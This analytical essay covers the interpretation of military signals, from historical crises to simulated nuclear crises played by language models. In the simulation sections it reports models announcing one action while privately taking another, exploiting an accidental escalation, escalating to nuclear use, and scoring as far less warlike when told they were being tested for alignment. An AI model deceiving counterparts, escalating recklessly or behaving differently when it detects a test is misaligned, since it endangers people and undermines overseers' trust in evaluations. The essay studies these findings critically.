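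The private message came with a threat of stronger action afterwards. According to Time's *What the New Documents Show*, when the American ambassador in Moscow asked a Soviet deputy foreign minister to pass the message on, the minister answered, "I am not a postman." Hanoi ignored the pause. An observer there who knew only about the flights would have seen fewer bombs in the North, more cameras overhead and more bombs in the South, roughly as if the Americans were preparing a larger campaign. Given what Johnson had written, an observer who concluded that they were would have been at least partly right.

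William Bundy, in *Draft Paper by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs*, thought that the May pause had seemed too short to impress the rest of the world. He did not want the next one to sound like an ultimatum, but admitted that everyone would expect the bombing to resume if it failed. The next pause lasted 37 days, from December 1965 to the end of January 1966. *Mission Impossible*, a history of that pause, records that American commanders had opposed anything more than a token halt because it would give the enemy time to recover. It also records a warning from Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador in Saigon, that Hanoi would see weakness. Poland sent an envoy to Hanoi to urge talks, and Ho Chi Minh told him very bluntly that the Americans should go home. Ho seems to have understood the offer and turned it down, so a clearer signal would probably have made no difference.

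The case closest to Laird's prediction came in late 1968, when the United States was the one reading the signal. Averell Harriman, the former chief American negotiator in Paris, later said that North Vietnam had withdrawn almost all its troops from the northern provinces of South Vietnam and moved half of them nearly 200 miles north of the border zone. The journalist I. F. Stone collected his remarks in The New York Review of Books in June 1969. Hanoi could not easily present the withdrawal as a concession, because it had never admitted having troops in the South. American military sources said the enemy was beaten and had left to re-equip. General Creighton Abrams, the American commander, had orders to apply maximum pressure and used the quiet in the north to move the First Cavalry Division south for new attacks.

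Harriman believed the United States had missed a chance for both sides to reduce the fighting. He may have been right, though negotiators tend to see openings, and Stone was a critic of the war. The officers also had some evidence. During another lull in 1969, Time's *Decision to Lower the Pressure* reported that they again thought the enemy was regrouping, at a time when intelligence estimated that 10,000 men a month were still entering the South. But the dispute made little difference on the battlefield, because Abrams was under orders to keep up the pressure whatever the withdrawal meant. Similarly, a weapon that counts only tactical gains attacks whatever the value of p.

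American actions were no easier to interpret. The United States stopped bombing the North on 31 October 1968 but moved the effort to South Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Stone cites Pentagon figures of almost 240,000 tons of bombs in September and October, and more than 245,000 tons the following January and February. A program would have registered either a complete halt or no restraint, depending on whether it tracked raids on the North or total tonnage.

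### Rules for holding fire

Designers could reply to Laird that a weapon can follow rules of restraint without understanding them. A ceasefire rule could forbid it to fire first in a named area after a set time. A hold-fire default could make it stop attacking when enemy fire falls below a certain level, unless a commander renews the order. A pursuit limit could stop it from chasing a retreating force past a line on the map. These rules need only a clock, a map and a count of incoming shots, so they would work even on a machine that interprets everything literally. Laird's weapon has none of them, and adding them would remove much of the danger he describes.

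A ceasefire rule does little during a silent pause like the withdrawal of 1968, because nobody announces when the pause starts. A hold-fire default covers silent pauses, but an opponent can exploit it by going quiet on purpose. If CSIS is right about the staggered waves at Ain al-Asad, Iran may have tried something similar against people. A pursuit limit gives a beaten force somewhere safe to recover.

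The earlier figures give a rough idea of how often an opponent could exploit a default of holding fire before the default did more harm than good. Suppose the weapon holds fire for one day, long enough to show whether the lull is an offer. If it is not, the delayed attack gains 7 points instead of 10. Waiting is worth 7 × (1 − p), which beats attacking at once whenever p is above about 6%. A short hold is therefore sensible even when a genuine offer is fairly unlikely. But an opponent that learned of the rule could stage lulls to rest its troops. If it staged twenty for every real offer, p would fall below 5% and the default would lose more points than it saved.

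Commanders could make the rule harder to abuse by letting weapons return fire, watching for resupply during the hold and varying how long it lasts. The rule is only a small disadvantage for missile defences, since they can keep shooting at whatever comes in. For offensive weapons, the disadvantage is greatest when the enemy looks most vulnerable, and a commander who believes the enemy is only regrouping will be tempted to switch off the default hold.

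## Deliberate ambiguity read by a system that must give an answer

A commander who varies how long weapons hold fire is trying to keep the opponent guessing. Governments often make threats vague for the same reason. This deliberate ambiguity can be about whether they would respond to an attack, or only about how. Sometimes a government even creates a danger it cannot fully control. Each method has a different effect on a human reader and causes a different problem for software that has to recommend an action.

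### Whether, how and by chance

For decades after 1979, the United States avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan. The Taiwan Relations Act of that year calls any attempt to settle the island's future by force a matter "of grave concern" but does not commit American troops. The vagueness is meant to make officials in Beijing fear that the Americans will come, and to make officials in Taipei doubt it enough not to risk a war by declaring independence. President Biden said several times that the United States would defend the island, and his staff then said that policy had not changed. A reader who knew the history would have treated the question as at least partly open, even though Biden's words, read literally, gave a clear answer.

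When a state is vague about how it would respond, its opponent has to imagine the punishment. In January 1991, days before the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush wrote to Saddam Hussein that Iraq would pay a "terrible price" if it used chemical or biological weapons, supported terrorism or destroyed Kuwait's oil fields. James Baker, his secretary of state, later wrote that he had deliberately given the Iraqis the impression that nuclear retaliation was possible, although Bush had already decided against it. Iraq used no chemical weapons, possibly because of the warning, but it set fire to hundreds of oil wells despite it.

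*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) describes a "threat that leaves something to chance." If a man in a rowing boat threatens to tip it over and drown both himself and his companion, the companion will not believe him, but if he starts rocking the boat, the danger is real even though he does not want to drown. A state can do something similar by entering a small war near a large one, or by putting forces where they may end up fighting whatever their government prefers. The opponent is supposed to fear events rather than the sender's intentions. Threatening a risk of war is also safer for the sender than threatening certain war. If the opponent goes ahead, a state that has threatened certain war must start one or lose its credibility, while a state that has created a one-in-twenty risk will probably avoid war. *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023) adds that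 backing down may damage a state's reputation less when the danger comes from outside both sides' control, because the crisis is then less of a test of wills.

Schelling was sceptical of vagueness about whether a state will respond. If a state keeps the choice entirely in its own hands and will not even say that it will act, its opponent may conclude that it would rather not, and call its bluff. He thought it made sense to keep an enemy guessing only about things the state cannot fully control. By that standard, the words "grave concern" protect Taiwan less than ships that might be caught up in the fighting. But Schelling was considering a single opponent, and a firmer promise to Taiwan might deter Beijing while encouraging Taipei.

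### Turning a vague threat into a decision

The crudest way for a system to handle a vague threat is to assume the worst, but the result depends on which outcome it treats as worst. If the system assumes that the sender will certainly carry out the threat, it advises holding back, and the threat deters more than its wording justifies. If the system assumes that the sender will attack in any case, it may advise striking first.

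A system can also discount anything short of a firm commitment. A program that searches for explicit promises would find none in "grave concern" and would ignore the phrase. The sender would probably not learn that its warning had failed until the attack.

The more sensible method is to estimate a probability and act once it passes a threshold. The invented government from the first section, for example, would lose 100 if it seized an island and met with retaliation. A larger power now says it would view a seizure with grave concern. Two decision aids use the same records, in which this power intervened after two of nine similar warnings, and both estimate the chance of intervention at about 22%. They differ only in the value they assign to the island.

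| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the island | 21 | 23 |
| Holds back if the chance of intervention exceeds | 21% | 23% |
| Expected value of seizing the island at 22% | −1 | +1 |
| Advice | Hold back | Seize it |

Neither system has misread the statement. Each rates the two choices almost equally, though one keeps the peace and the other may start a war. One more recorded case could also change the advice. If the larger power stayed out in that case, the estimate would fall to 20%, and both systems would advise seizing the island. If it intervened, the estimate would rise to 30%, and both would advise against seizing it.

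A minister has a threshold too, but is unlikely to know exactly where it lies, and a cabinet contains several ministers, each with their own. When the evidence is close to the threshold, people tend to delay, consult allies or take a smaller step. Designers can give software those options as well. If they give it only two options, it will choose one however weak the evidence is, and every copy will choose the same one.

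Ambiguity about how a state would respond makes the calculation even more sensitive. Suppose conventional retaliation would do Iraq 30 units of harm and nuclear retaliation 10,000. If the chance of a nuclear response is 0.1%, the expected harm is about 40. At 1%, it is about 130. A system could not learn from past crises which figure is right, since no state has ever retaliated with nuclear weapons for a chemical attack. Its advice would rest almost entirely on a number somebody had guessed. Human leaders have no better number, but they may be frightened without one, and the warning relies on that fear.

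A machine could miss Schelling's kind of threat entirely. A program that estimates intentions would find, correctly, that the sender does not want a war, and might report little danger. Learning from past outcomes can also mislead it. If each of 20 crises carries a one-in-twenty risk of war, the chance that none of them ends in war is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A system that only counted wars would put the risk at zero after this fairly ordinary run of luck. Schelling compared this mistake to deciding that Russian roulette is safe after surviving one round. People make it too, but a programmer can prevent it in software by setting the initial risk estimate above zero and letting a few crises without war lower it only slightly.

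### The nuclear alert of October 1969

In 1969 the Nixon administration sent a signal so vague that historians still disagree about what it meant. On 13 October, without telling the public or allies, it began moving American nuclear forces around the world to higher readiness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969), an order to the commander of the strategic bombers, required actions that the Soviets could detect but would not find threatening, starting with a halt to all training flights. *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (Burr and Kimball, 2002) describes further measures, including radio silence, loading nuclear weapons onto extra bombers, and sending as many missile submarines to sea as possible. Nuclear-armed aircraft were due to start flying circuits over eastern Alaska late on 26 October. The alert ended on 30 October.

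The Federation of American Scientists article *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* quotes General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who complained afterwards that he could hardly measure the alert's success when its objectives were "unknown". The usual explanation is Nixon's "madman theory", the idea that opponents would give way if they thought he might do anything. According to the National Security Archive (2023), a White House memorandum from March 1969 proposed making Moscow worry that Washington "may get out of control", so that Moscow would press North Vietnam to make peace. But State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation. They offered a second possibility, that Nixon wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China.

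The Vietnam explanation has better support. During the alert, Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, wrote in his diary that Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had described "signal-type activity" meant to jar the Soviets and the North Vietnamese. The entry doesn't rule out a second purpose. Under the first, Nixon wanted Moscow to put pressure on an ally; under the second, he wanted it to leave a rival alone. Soviet observers could have tracked every bomber without learning which he wanted.

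It is still uncertain how Soviet leaders interpreted the alert. The CIA reported on 27 October that it had seen no sign of acute concern and no mention of the alert in Soviet media or diplomacy. But the armed flights had been due to begin only a day earlier, so the report is weak evidence about their effect. Burr and Kimball report that the Soviet navy did notice American ships in the Gulf of Aden. The Los Angeles Times' *Nixon Ordered Secret Nuclear Alert Amid Vietnam War* suggests that Moscow may not have cared, may have had less influence over Hanoi than Nixon believed, or may have missed the alert entirely. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, judge the alert ineffective and dangerous.

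The alert was meant to look like a threat that leaves something to chance, but it was only partly one. Nixon wanted to seem as if he might lose control, yet Pentagon planners rejected extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because they might cause an incident. He did lose some control to his own commanders. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* describes how they resisted or ignored parts of their orders and carried out other parts more vigorously, as suited their own organisations. A Soviet analyst could therefore have mistaken a general's idea for a message from the president.

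An automated warning system would probably have detected something, since bombs on aircraft not normally on alert later appeared on the KGB's list of indicators. But a program that counted aircraft in the air might have recorded a calmer week than usual, because the training flights had stopped. If its operators had asked what the alert was for, nobody could have checked its answer, then or now. The best answer would have been a list of possible purposes, without much confidence in any of them.

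A feint earlier that year shows the purpose of such signals more clearly. The US Navy practised laying mines so that North Vietnam would think a blockade was coming, and its plan aimed to put Hanoi's leaders in a "state of indecision". The feint failed to intimidate them. A system with a single threshold cannot be undecided. It would either have advised preparing for a blockade or not, and the Americans could not have controlled which.

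### Software and presidential directives

If outside observers cannot work out a signal's purpose, the sender's own papers may help, and software can at least search them. In *Assessing the Applicability of Natural Language Processing to Traditional Social Science Methodology*, LeMay, Lane and colleagues (2025) tested this at Los Alamos National Laboratory by using software to search 404 directives from Presidents Reagan, Bush and Clinton for those that dealt with nuclear signalling towards the Soviet Union or Russia.

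Their program used topic modelling, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents. It produced 40 topics, one of which included "missile", "base", "strategic" and "deploy". Analysts then linked each topic to up to three of seven categories, such as threats of force, movements of forces and arms control, or filed it under "other". The program flagged a directive if it contained the word "nuclear" and less than half of its content fell under "other". Meanwhile, the analysts skimmed the same directives and made their own selection.

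The program flagged 146 of the 404 directives as relevant, and the analysts chose 134. They disagreed about 59, and a review found that the analysts were wrong about 13 of those. After these corrections, the program was right about 358 directives, an accuracy of just over 88%. Of those it flagged, 118 were relevant, a precision of just over 80%, and it missed 18 relevant ones. The accuracy is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because most of the directives were irrelevant and a program that flagged nothing would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

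The program was much less reliable at identifying what the documents contained. It put 80 directives in the funding category, where the analysts put 23, and it found fewer about arms control than they did. LeMay and colleagues did not check whether the two methods gave the same categories to the same documents. The directives were also instructions to the American government, not messages to Moscow, so the test did not cover the hard part of reading a signal.

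Topic modelling is a particularly poor tool for ambiguity because it ignores word order. "We will respond if they attack" and "they will attack if we respond" contain the same words, so a topic model treats them as the same, while a language model can at least tell them apart. One of the 40 topics collected words such as "would", "could" and "seek", which often make a threat vague, and the analysts filed it under "other". That was reasonable for finding documents about missiles, but it discarded much of what a reader of ambiguous threats would need. The researchers, who did the work in 2023 and 2024, expected newer tools to give different results.

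### Johnson's argument and a possible reply

James Johnson, who warned that military AI may inherit human biases, also argues that it will handle ambiguity badly. His *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* repeats RAND's prediction that machines will be worse than people at understanding deterrent signals. It presents the prediction as a lesson of the wargame, but the wargame hardly tested it.

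*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) starts from a model of decision-making by the American military theorist John Boyd, in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. They orient themselves by using culture, experience and knowledge of the situation to make sense of what they see. Johnson argues that machine learning finds patterns in past data, while a person facing something new can look for the explanation that fits best. He expects AI predictions to get worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear crises. He also describes nuclear deterrence as a contest of perception in which adversaries keep each other guessing.

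This argument, like others that rest on scarce data, is weaker when applied to language models, which can list several explanations for an unfamiliar event and say what would count for or against each. *AI Arms and Influence* reports sophisticated strategic behaviour by such models, and a model that can make itself unpredictable in a simulated crisis may also recognise deliberate unpredictability in an opponent. Johnson still holds his view, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025) that AI's lack of context becomes critical when an adversary's actions are ambiguous. He imagines an American ship whose AI mistakes a Chinese drone swarm on reconnaissance for an imminent attack and strikes first. This fictional scenario illustrates his concern but is not evidence for it.

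Johnson's own work supplies much of the opposing case. In his 2023 article he quotes Jervis's observation that a leader who already believes an adversary is hostile will take ambiguous information as proof. He adds that exhaustion, time pressure and fear make leaders worse at noticing subtle signals, and accepts that AI tools might relieve some of the strain. A system that reported "22%, but it could easily be 4% or 40%" might therefore serve a frightened leader better than the leader's own certainty.

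The range is useful only if someone can act on it. Suppose that 4% and 40% are equally likely to be the true figure, and that the government with its eye on the island can find out which by sending an envoy, at a cost of 1. If the answer is 4%, it seizes the island, and if the answer is 40%, it holds back. For the two systems in the table, the expected value of asking first is

first system: ½ × (21 − 4) − 1 = 7.5

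second system: ½ × (23 − 4) − 1 = 8.5

The two systems that gave opposite advice now agree, because both do better by asking than by acting at once. With no uncertainty about the 22% figure, asking would have gained them nothing. Reporting uncertainty can therefore remove the sudden jump at the threshold, if the software has a third option and there is time to use it.

However, a government that is vague on purpose will usually refuse to answer the envoy. An opponent that still wants to know may test it with a small provocation, which is more dangerous than sending an envoy. Delay is also dangerous against Schelling's kind of threat, because the risk continues while the reader thinks. A risk of 1% a week adds up to nearly 10% over ten weeks.

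The reported uncertainty also has to be accurate. A system is well calibrated if events it gives a 22% chance happen about 22% of the time. Telling a true rate of 22% from one of 30% takes roughly a hundred comparable cases, and there have not been that many comparable nuclear threats. Developers could test a system on tariff threats and fishing disputes, which are common, but nobody knows whether good calibration on those would carry over to a nuclear alert.

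## How language models read signals in simulated crises

Nuclear crises are too rare to test a system's judgement on, so researchers have put language models in charge of countries in simulated ones. Simulations also record what each side meant to do when it sent a signal, which historians seldom have a record of. But most of the researchers wanted to know how readily the models would escalate, and only some of their results are relevant to how well the models read each other's signals.

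Later papers usually start from two studies published in 2024. In one, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play a game of international rivalry. Elbaum and Panter (2025) describe and partly repeat this study in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. In each run, a single model played eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Every model escalated early on, and none had calmed the conflict by the end. The most aggressive model was the only one not trained on human feedback, a process in which people score a model's answers and further training rewards the kind they prefer.

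In the other study, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers changed when the scenario did. Few studies so far compare models with people in this way. Neither result shows whether an aggressive choice came from misjudging the opponent or from a preference for force.

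### Payne's tournament

Kenneth Payne of King's College London designed a game that partly separates the two. In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, he had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had more and better nuclear weapons, and the other had a much larger army.

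On every turn, a model first assessed the situation and how closely the opponent's past actions had matched its statements. It then forecast the opponent's next action. Finally, it publicly announced an action and privately chose the one it would take, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a score hidden from the models, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

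Each model saw the opponent's announcement only on the next turn, together with the action the opponent had taken. One passage of the paper describes the announcements as a way to communicate within a turn, but the detailed rules exclude this. The models therefore had to predict the opponent's next action from a record of earlier announcements and actions, which is closer to judging a reputation than to reading a fresh signal. They never had to decide whether to believe an announcement before seeing what the opponent did, except with conditional threats, which referred to later turns.

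### How accurate the forecasts were

| Model | Average error, in ladder points | Average tendency | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 points too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 points too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 points too high | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression. Gemini tended to overestimate aggression, the error Laird feared in autonomous weapons, but it also made large underestimates.

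These figures are a poor measure of whether a model could tell a show of force from an attack. On Payne's ladder, large exercises and deployments score 40, and a full-scale conventional assault scores 80. If a model forecast an exercise and the opponent invaded, the forecast was only 40 points off and counted as accurate. Most neighbouring rungs in the nuclear part of the ladder are at least 100 points apart, so the averages depend heavily on how often games became nuclear.

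Payne also reports the same average errors twice, first for games without a deadline and then for the whole tournament. The averages therefore can't show how much worse the forecasts became as a deadline approached, and the evidence for that comes from individual games.

### Restraint with and without a deadline

Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. In these, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then practised it. Its opponents concluded that they could pressure it with little risk, and it lost all four of its games against other models.

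GPT-5.2's opponents read its restraint correctly. They expected it to continue and took advantage of it, much as Laird's imagined weapon exploits a lull. Understanding GPT-5.2 better would not have made them less aggressive, because exploiting a restrained opponent was a good way to win this game.

The other 12 games had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and GPT-5.2 won six of the eight it played. Its opponents kept relying on its reputation after that reputation no longer applied. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, which scores 850, and won.

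Gemini made similar errors in two games. In one, it noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might hide a real strike, but still forecast a milder action. In both games, GPT-5.2 chose an action at least 600 points above Gemini's forecast, and random accidents then turned those choices into full nuclear war. Gemini could not have predicted the accidents, but its forecasts were already badly wrong before they happened.

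These are misreadings because Claude and Gemini identified the restraint correctly but inferred the wrong reason for it. GPT-5.2 had apparently held back because there were turns left. On the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. Its opponents also had information about the deadline and could have accounted for how it might change GPT-5.2's behavior.

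The deadline games also had different stakes, including the survival of the regime, so Payne concedes that he cannot fully isolate the effect of time. Chupilkin (2026) isolates it with a simpler experiment in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. Two copies of a model chose in each round whether to attack or do nothing, and the game ended at the first attack. A model did best by attacking an opponent that did nothing, and worst by being attacked while doing nothing. When the models did not know how long the game would last, 65% of 80 games ended in war. When they knew it would last ten rounds, every game did. Game theory predicts this, since neither player has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has one in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

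In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 also misjudged Claude. At low levels of the ladder, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but between 200 and 500 points it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. GPT-5.2 attributed this pattern to "poor self-calibration", but Claude's private notes describe it as deliberate. If those notes are accurate, GPT-5.2 identified the pattern correctly but mistook a deliberate choice for an error. The notes may be inaccurate, because a model's stated reasons are not always what produced its choice.

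### The same warning read in two ways

One scenario comes close to testing whether a model would mistake an opponent's preparations for an attack. Each side was told that the other was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive.

In a game against GPT-5.2, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had announced a "final nuclear warning" three turns in a row. Gemini decided the warnings were cover for the last preparations and launched a full nuclear attack on the fourth turn. In a game against Gemini, Claude pointed out significant gaps in the intelligence and began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions. By the fourth turn, it was suggesting that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for a first strike. Claude de-escalated and later won.

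One model acted roughly as Laird would expect, while another more or less named the problem he describes and avoided it. Gemini's behavior was partly understandable, because the scenario had included a warning that an attack was coming and GPT-5.2 was already using nuclear weapons by then, so this was no longer just a show of force.

### Threats that opponents defied

In Payne's tournament, opponents usually did not de-escalate after a nuclear-level action, defined as anything at or above an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. They de-escalated after 25% of the 268 such actions for which Payne could observe a response. They did so about as often after explicit conditional threats (77 of 285, or 27%). For actions at or above a limited nuclear strike, the rate is 18% in the paper's text but 14% (4 of 28) in a table of results.

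Most of these responses probably reflect a preference for escalation that the scoring encouraged, so they don't show that the models misunderstood the threats. After each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. A model that believed a threat completely would still lose territory by backing down. The 25% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often models de-escalated when nobody had threatened them.

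The ladder included eight conciliatory options, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. Payne finds this puzzling and somewhat alarming. He suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to concede, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The prompts gave them good reason to see concessions that way. The prompt for the alliance scenario included the warning that backing down "will be interpreted as strategic weakness".

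The ladder's labels also make the models look less conciliatory than they were. They chose "Return to Start Line", a withdrawal of all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 45 times. Many governments would call that a large concession, but Payne scored it at zero, as less conciliatory than a symbolic gesture. Because the models offered so little else, the tournament barely tested how a model reads a peace offer. The same gap weakened RAND's 2020 game.

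### Accidents that opponents could not recognise

Payne added accidents to imitate malfunctions and unauthorised acts. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three rungs higher. Only the side that suffered the accident learned of it. Accidents affected 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games.

Opponents treated these accidents as deliberate. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human habit of explaining other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. The term seems misapplied because the models had no evidence that the actions were accidental, rather than misreading evidence they had.

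It was also reasonable for the models to assume that an opponent's escalation was deliberate. In the middle of the escalation ladder, Claude went beyond what it had announced 70% of the time, and accidents could explain at most 15 percentage points of that. An opponent that took every such case as deliberate would have been right about four times in five. Each model knew that accidents happened to it, so a more careful opponent might have mentioned that possibility, but it should still have thought intent more likely.

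The senders deserve more of the criticism. The game prompted each model to consider announcing that its last move was unintended, but none did. Some planned to exploit the confusion. Gemini wrote that an accident had probably made it look more reckless than it was, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. Opponents might not have believed an explanation, especially from a model like Claude, which had a record of going further than it announced.

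### How far the results carry over

Payne based the two fictional countries loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, and one briefing described the other side's leader as erratic, with a dangerously high tolerance for risk. A model that interpreted that leader's ambiguous moves as aggressive may have been relying on its briefing. Payne responds that each model played both countries and that the models behaved very differently with the same information. This is a good argument that the briefing didn't determine everything, but it doesn't show what the models would have done without it.

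His most quotable result, nuclear use in 95% of games, should be interpreted with some care. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 76 escalation scenarios with real countries in the leading role and asked them to choose one of five options. Each model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 was tested in both experiments.

Part of the difference lies in what each paper counts. A game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions. If models used nuclear weapons in 2% of decisions, independently each time, the share of games with at least one use would be

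1 − 0.98³¹ = 47%

Payne's count also includes threats to destroy cities, which rank above a limited nuclear strike on his escalation ladder. The rest of the difference may well come from the rules, since the benchmark had no opponent to beat or territory to win.

The benchmark gives another reason for caution about drawing conclusions from 21 games. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model gave a nuclear answer on some runs and a non-nuclear answer on others. Models chose nuclear options in 31% of cases when they advised North Korea and in about 10% when they advised the United States. This difference might reflect bias or a reasonable view of the two countries' positions. Language may also matter. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often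 when they reason in Japanese, which is the idea behind *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026).

Payne had no human players to compare with his models. People told that the highest bidder gains territory might also escalate or fail to foresee a desperate move on the last turn. Existing comparisons between people and models have had conflicting results. Lamparth's experts were less aggressive than some models, but the people in the National Security Institute's game about Taiwan were more aggressive than the AI.

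A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. When he added one sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's score dropped. The models also gave less weight to the chance of winning. Few prompts mention a test so directly, but a model may also detect one from unrealistic details, such as countries called Alpha and Beta.

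That experiment included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which are much newer than Payne's models, but the models did not have to interpret anything an opponent had done. Payne warned that newer versions might behave differently. There seem to be no published crisis games with the models released in autumn 2026, so nobody outside the companies that make them can say whether these models still fail near deadlines.

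### Reducing escalation by changing the prompt

Users can tell a model not to escalate too readily. Elbaum and Panter tried this with Mistral-7B, a small model they chose because its developer had done little to train it to avoid harmful answers. They ran Rivera's game from its peaceful starting point ten times per condition and scored every action, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

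| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | not stated | 8% |
| Ask for private thoughts on balancing objectives and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for private thoughts on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |

Temperature controls how much randomness there is in a model's choice of words. The request to think about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear actions, which were already rare. The countries still escalated over the 14 days under every condition, but the score on the final day was about 40% lower with either the lowest temperature or the de-escalation request.

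These are large effects for such simple measures. They probably changed the model's preferences more than its understanding. The research summary, the only addition to include a warning about misinterpretation, had the smallest effect. The largest came from asking the model to look for ways to de-escalate, which gave it no information about its opponents.

A change in preference may be all that a user needs, but a model that leans towards restraint will be slower to respond when an attack is real. The experiment could not measure the harm from that delay, because it began in peacetime and did not score whether the countries achieved their objectives. Low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is a good one. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use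 most often.

Ten runs of one small model can't support Elbaum and Panter's conclusion that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The runs do show that a tendency to escalate in a game depends partly on how the game is set up, which also applies to Payne's tournament.

### Messages between models

In Chupilkin's game, models choose between attacking and doing nothing. When they could also send each other public messages, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65% to 42.5%. Chupilkin attributes this drop to signalling and reciprocity. The models may have believed one another's reassurances.

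The option to send messages apparently made the models more peaceful, but there is no sign that reading the messages did. Each model wrote its message when it chose its action, and the other model saw the message only in the next round. In the version with messages, 34 of 80 games ended in war, after an average of 0.03 peaceful rounds, so all but one of those wars must have begun in the first round, before either model had a message to read. Of the 47 games that got past the first round, one later ended in war. Without messages, 29 games got past the first round, and one of those later ended in war.

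Two experiments from the autumn of 2026 examine the effects of messages more closely. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) studied four small models playing simple two-choice games in 19,200 matches of ten rounds each. In some matches, each model sent the other a non-binding one-sentence message before choosing. The models switched choices between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. They also cooperated more and scored higher when they exchanged messages.

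A steadier opponent is easier to predict, so messages might indirectly help models read each other. But most matches without messages that involved two of the models, Qwen and Granite, consisted of near-perfect alternation, even in games where one choice was always better. The messages largely corrected this fault, which no government is known to have. In five of 96 comparisons, they made behaviour less steady.

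In *When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026), models including GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 could send only ten numbers and were not told what the numbers meant. The senders often reused values from the table of rewards. The receivers' choices varied with the numbers another model had written, but in single-round games they did not vary with random numbers from a computer program. This is fairly good evidence that the receivers were responding to something in the signals.

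It is hard to say whether the models understood each other's numerical messages, since the numbers had no agreed meaning. The messages' effect on cooperation differed between models and followed no predictable pattern. When both models were told to be selfish, messages tended to make them cooperate less. People also found the numbers difficult to interpret, which would be a problem for any government whose software exchanged such signals with a rival's.

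### Tests on real deployments

None of these experiments gives a model an alert or a deployment and measures whether the model interprets its purpose correctly. No published experiment seems to do so under controlled conditions.

*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) tests language models' military knowledge, including the purposes of deployments and exercises and the strategic signals that military events send. The answers come from defence news and official press releases. A model therefore does well if it gives the same purpose as the source, which for an official release is the sender's own explanation. Russia's explanation for its troops in Belarus in early 2022 would have counted as correct on the same basis.

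The closest thing to a real test used the American build-up before the attack on Iran of 28 February 2026. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave several models the news reports available the day before and asked what would happen. The models' training had ended earlier, so they could not have known the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the deployment was "not merely signaling" and that the president would lose credibility if he withdrew it. The other models also mostly expected strikes.

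The models' answers changed depending on the question. When asked whether Washington might prefer sanctions or diplomacy, GPT-5.4 cited progress in the Geneva talks and answered that the president wanted leverage more than war. Gemini 3.1 Flash had earlier described the build-up as genuine preparation but now described it as pressure for a deal. Each model answered every question without seeing its earlier answers. Claude's answers were the most consistent, and they matched what later happened.

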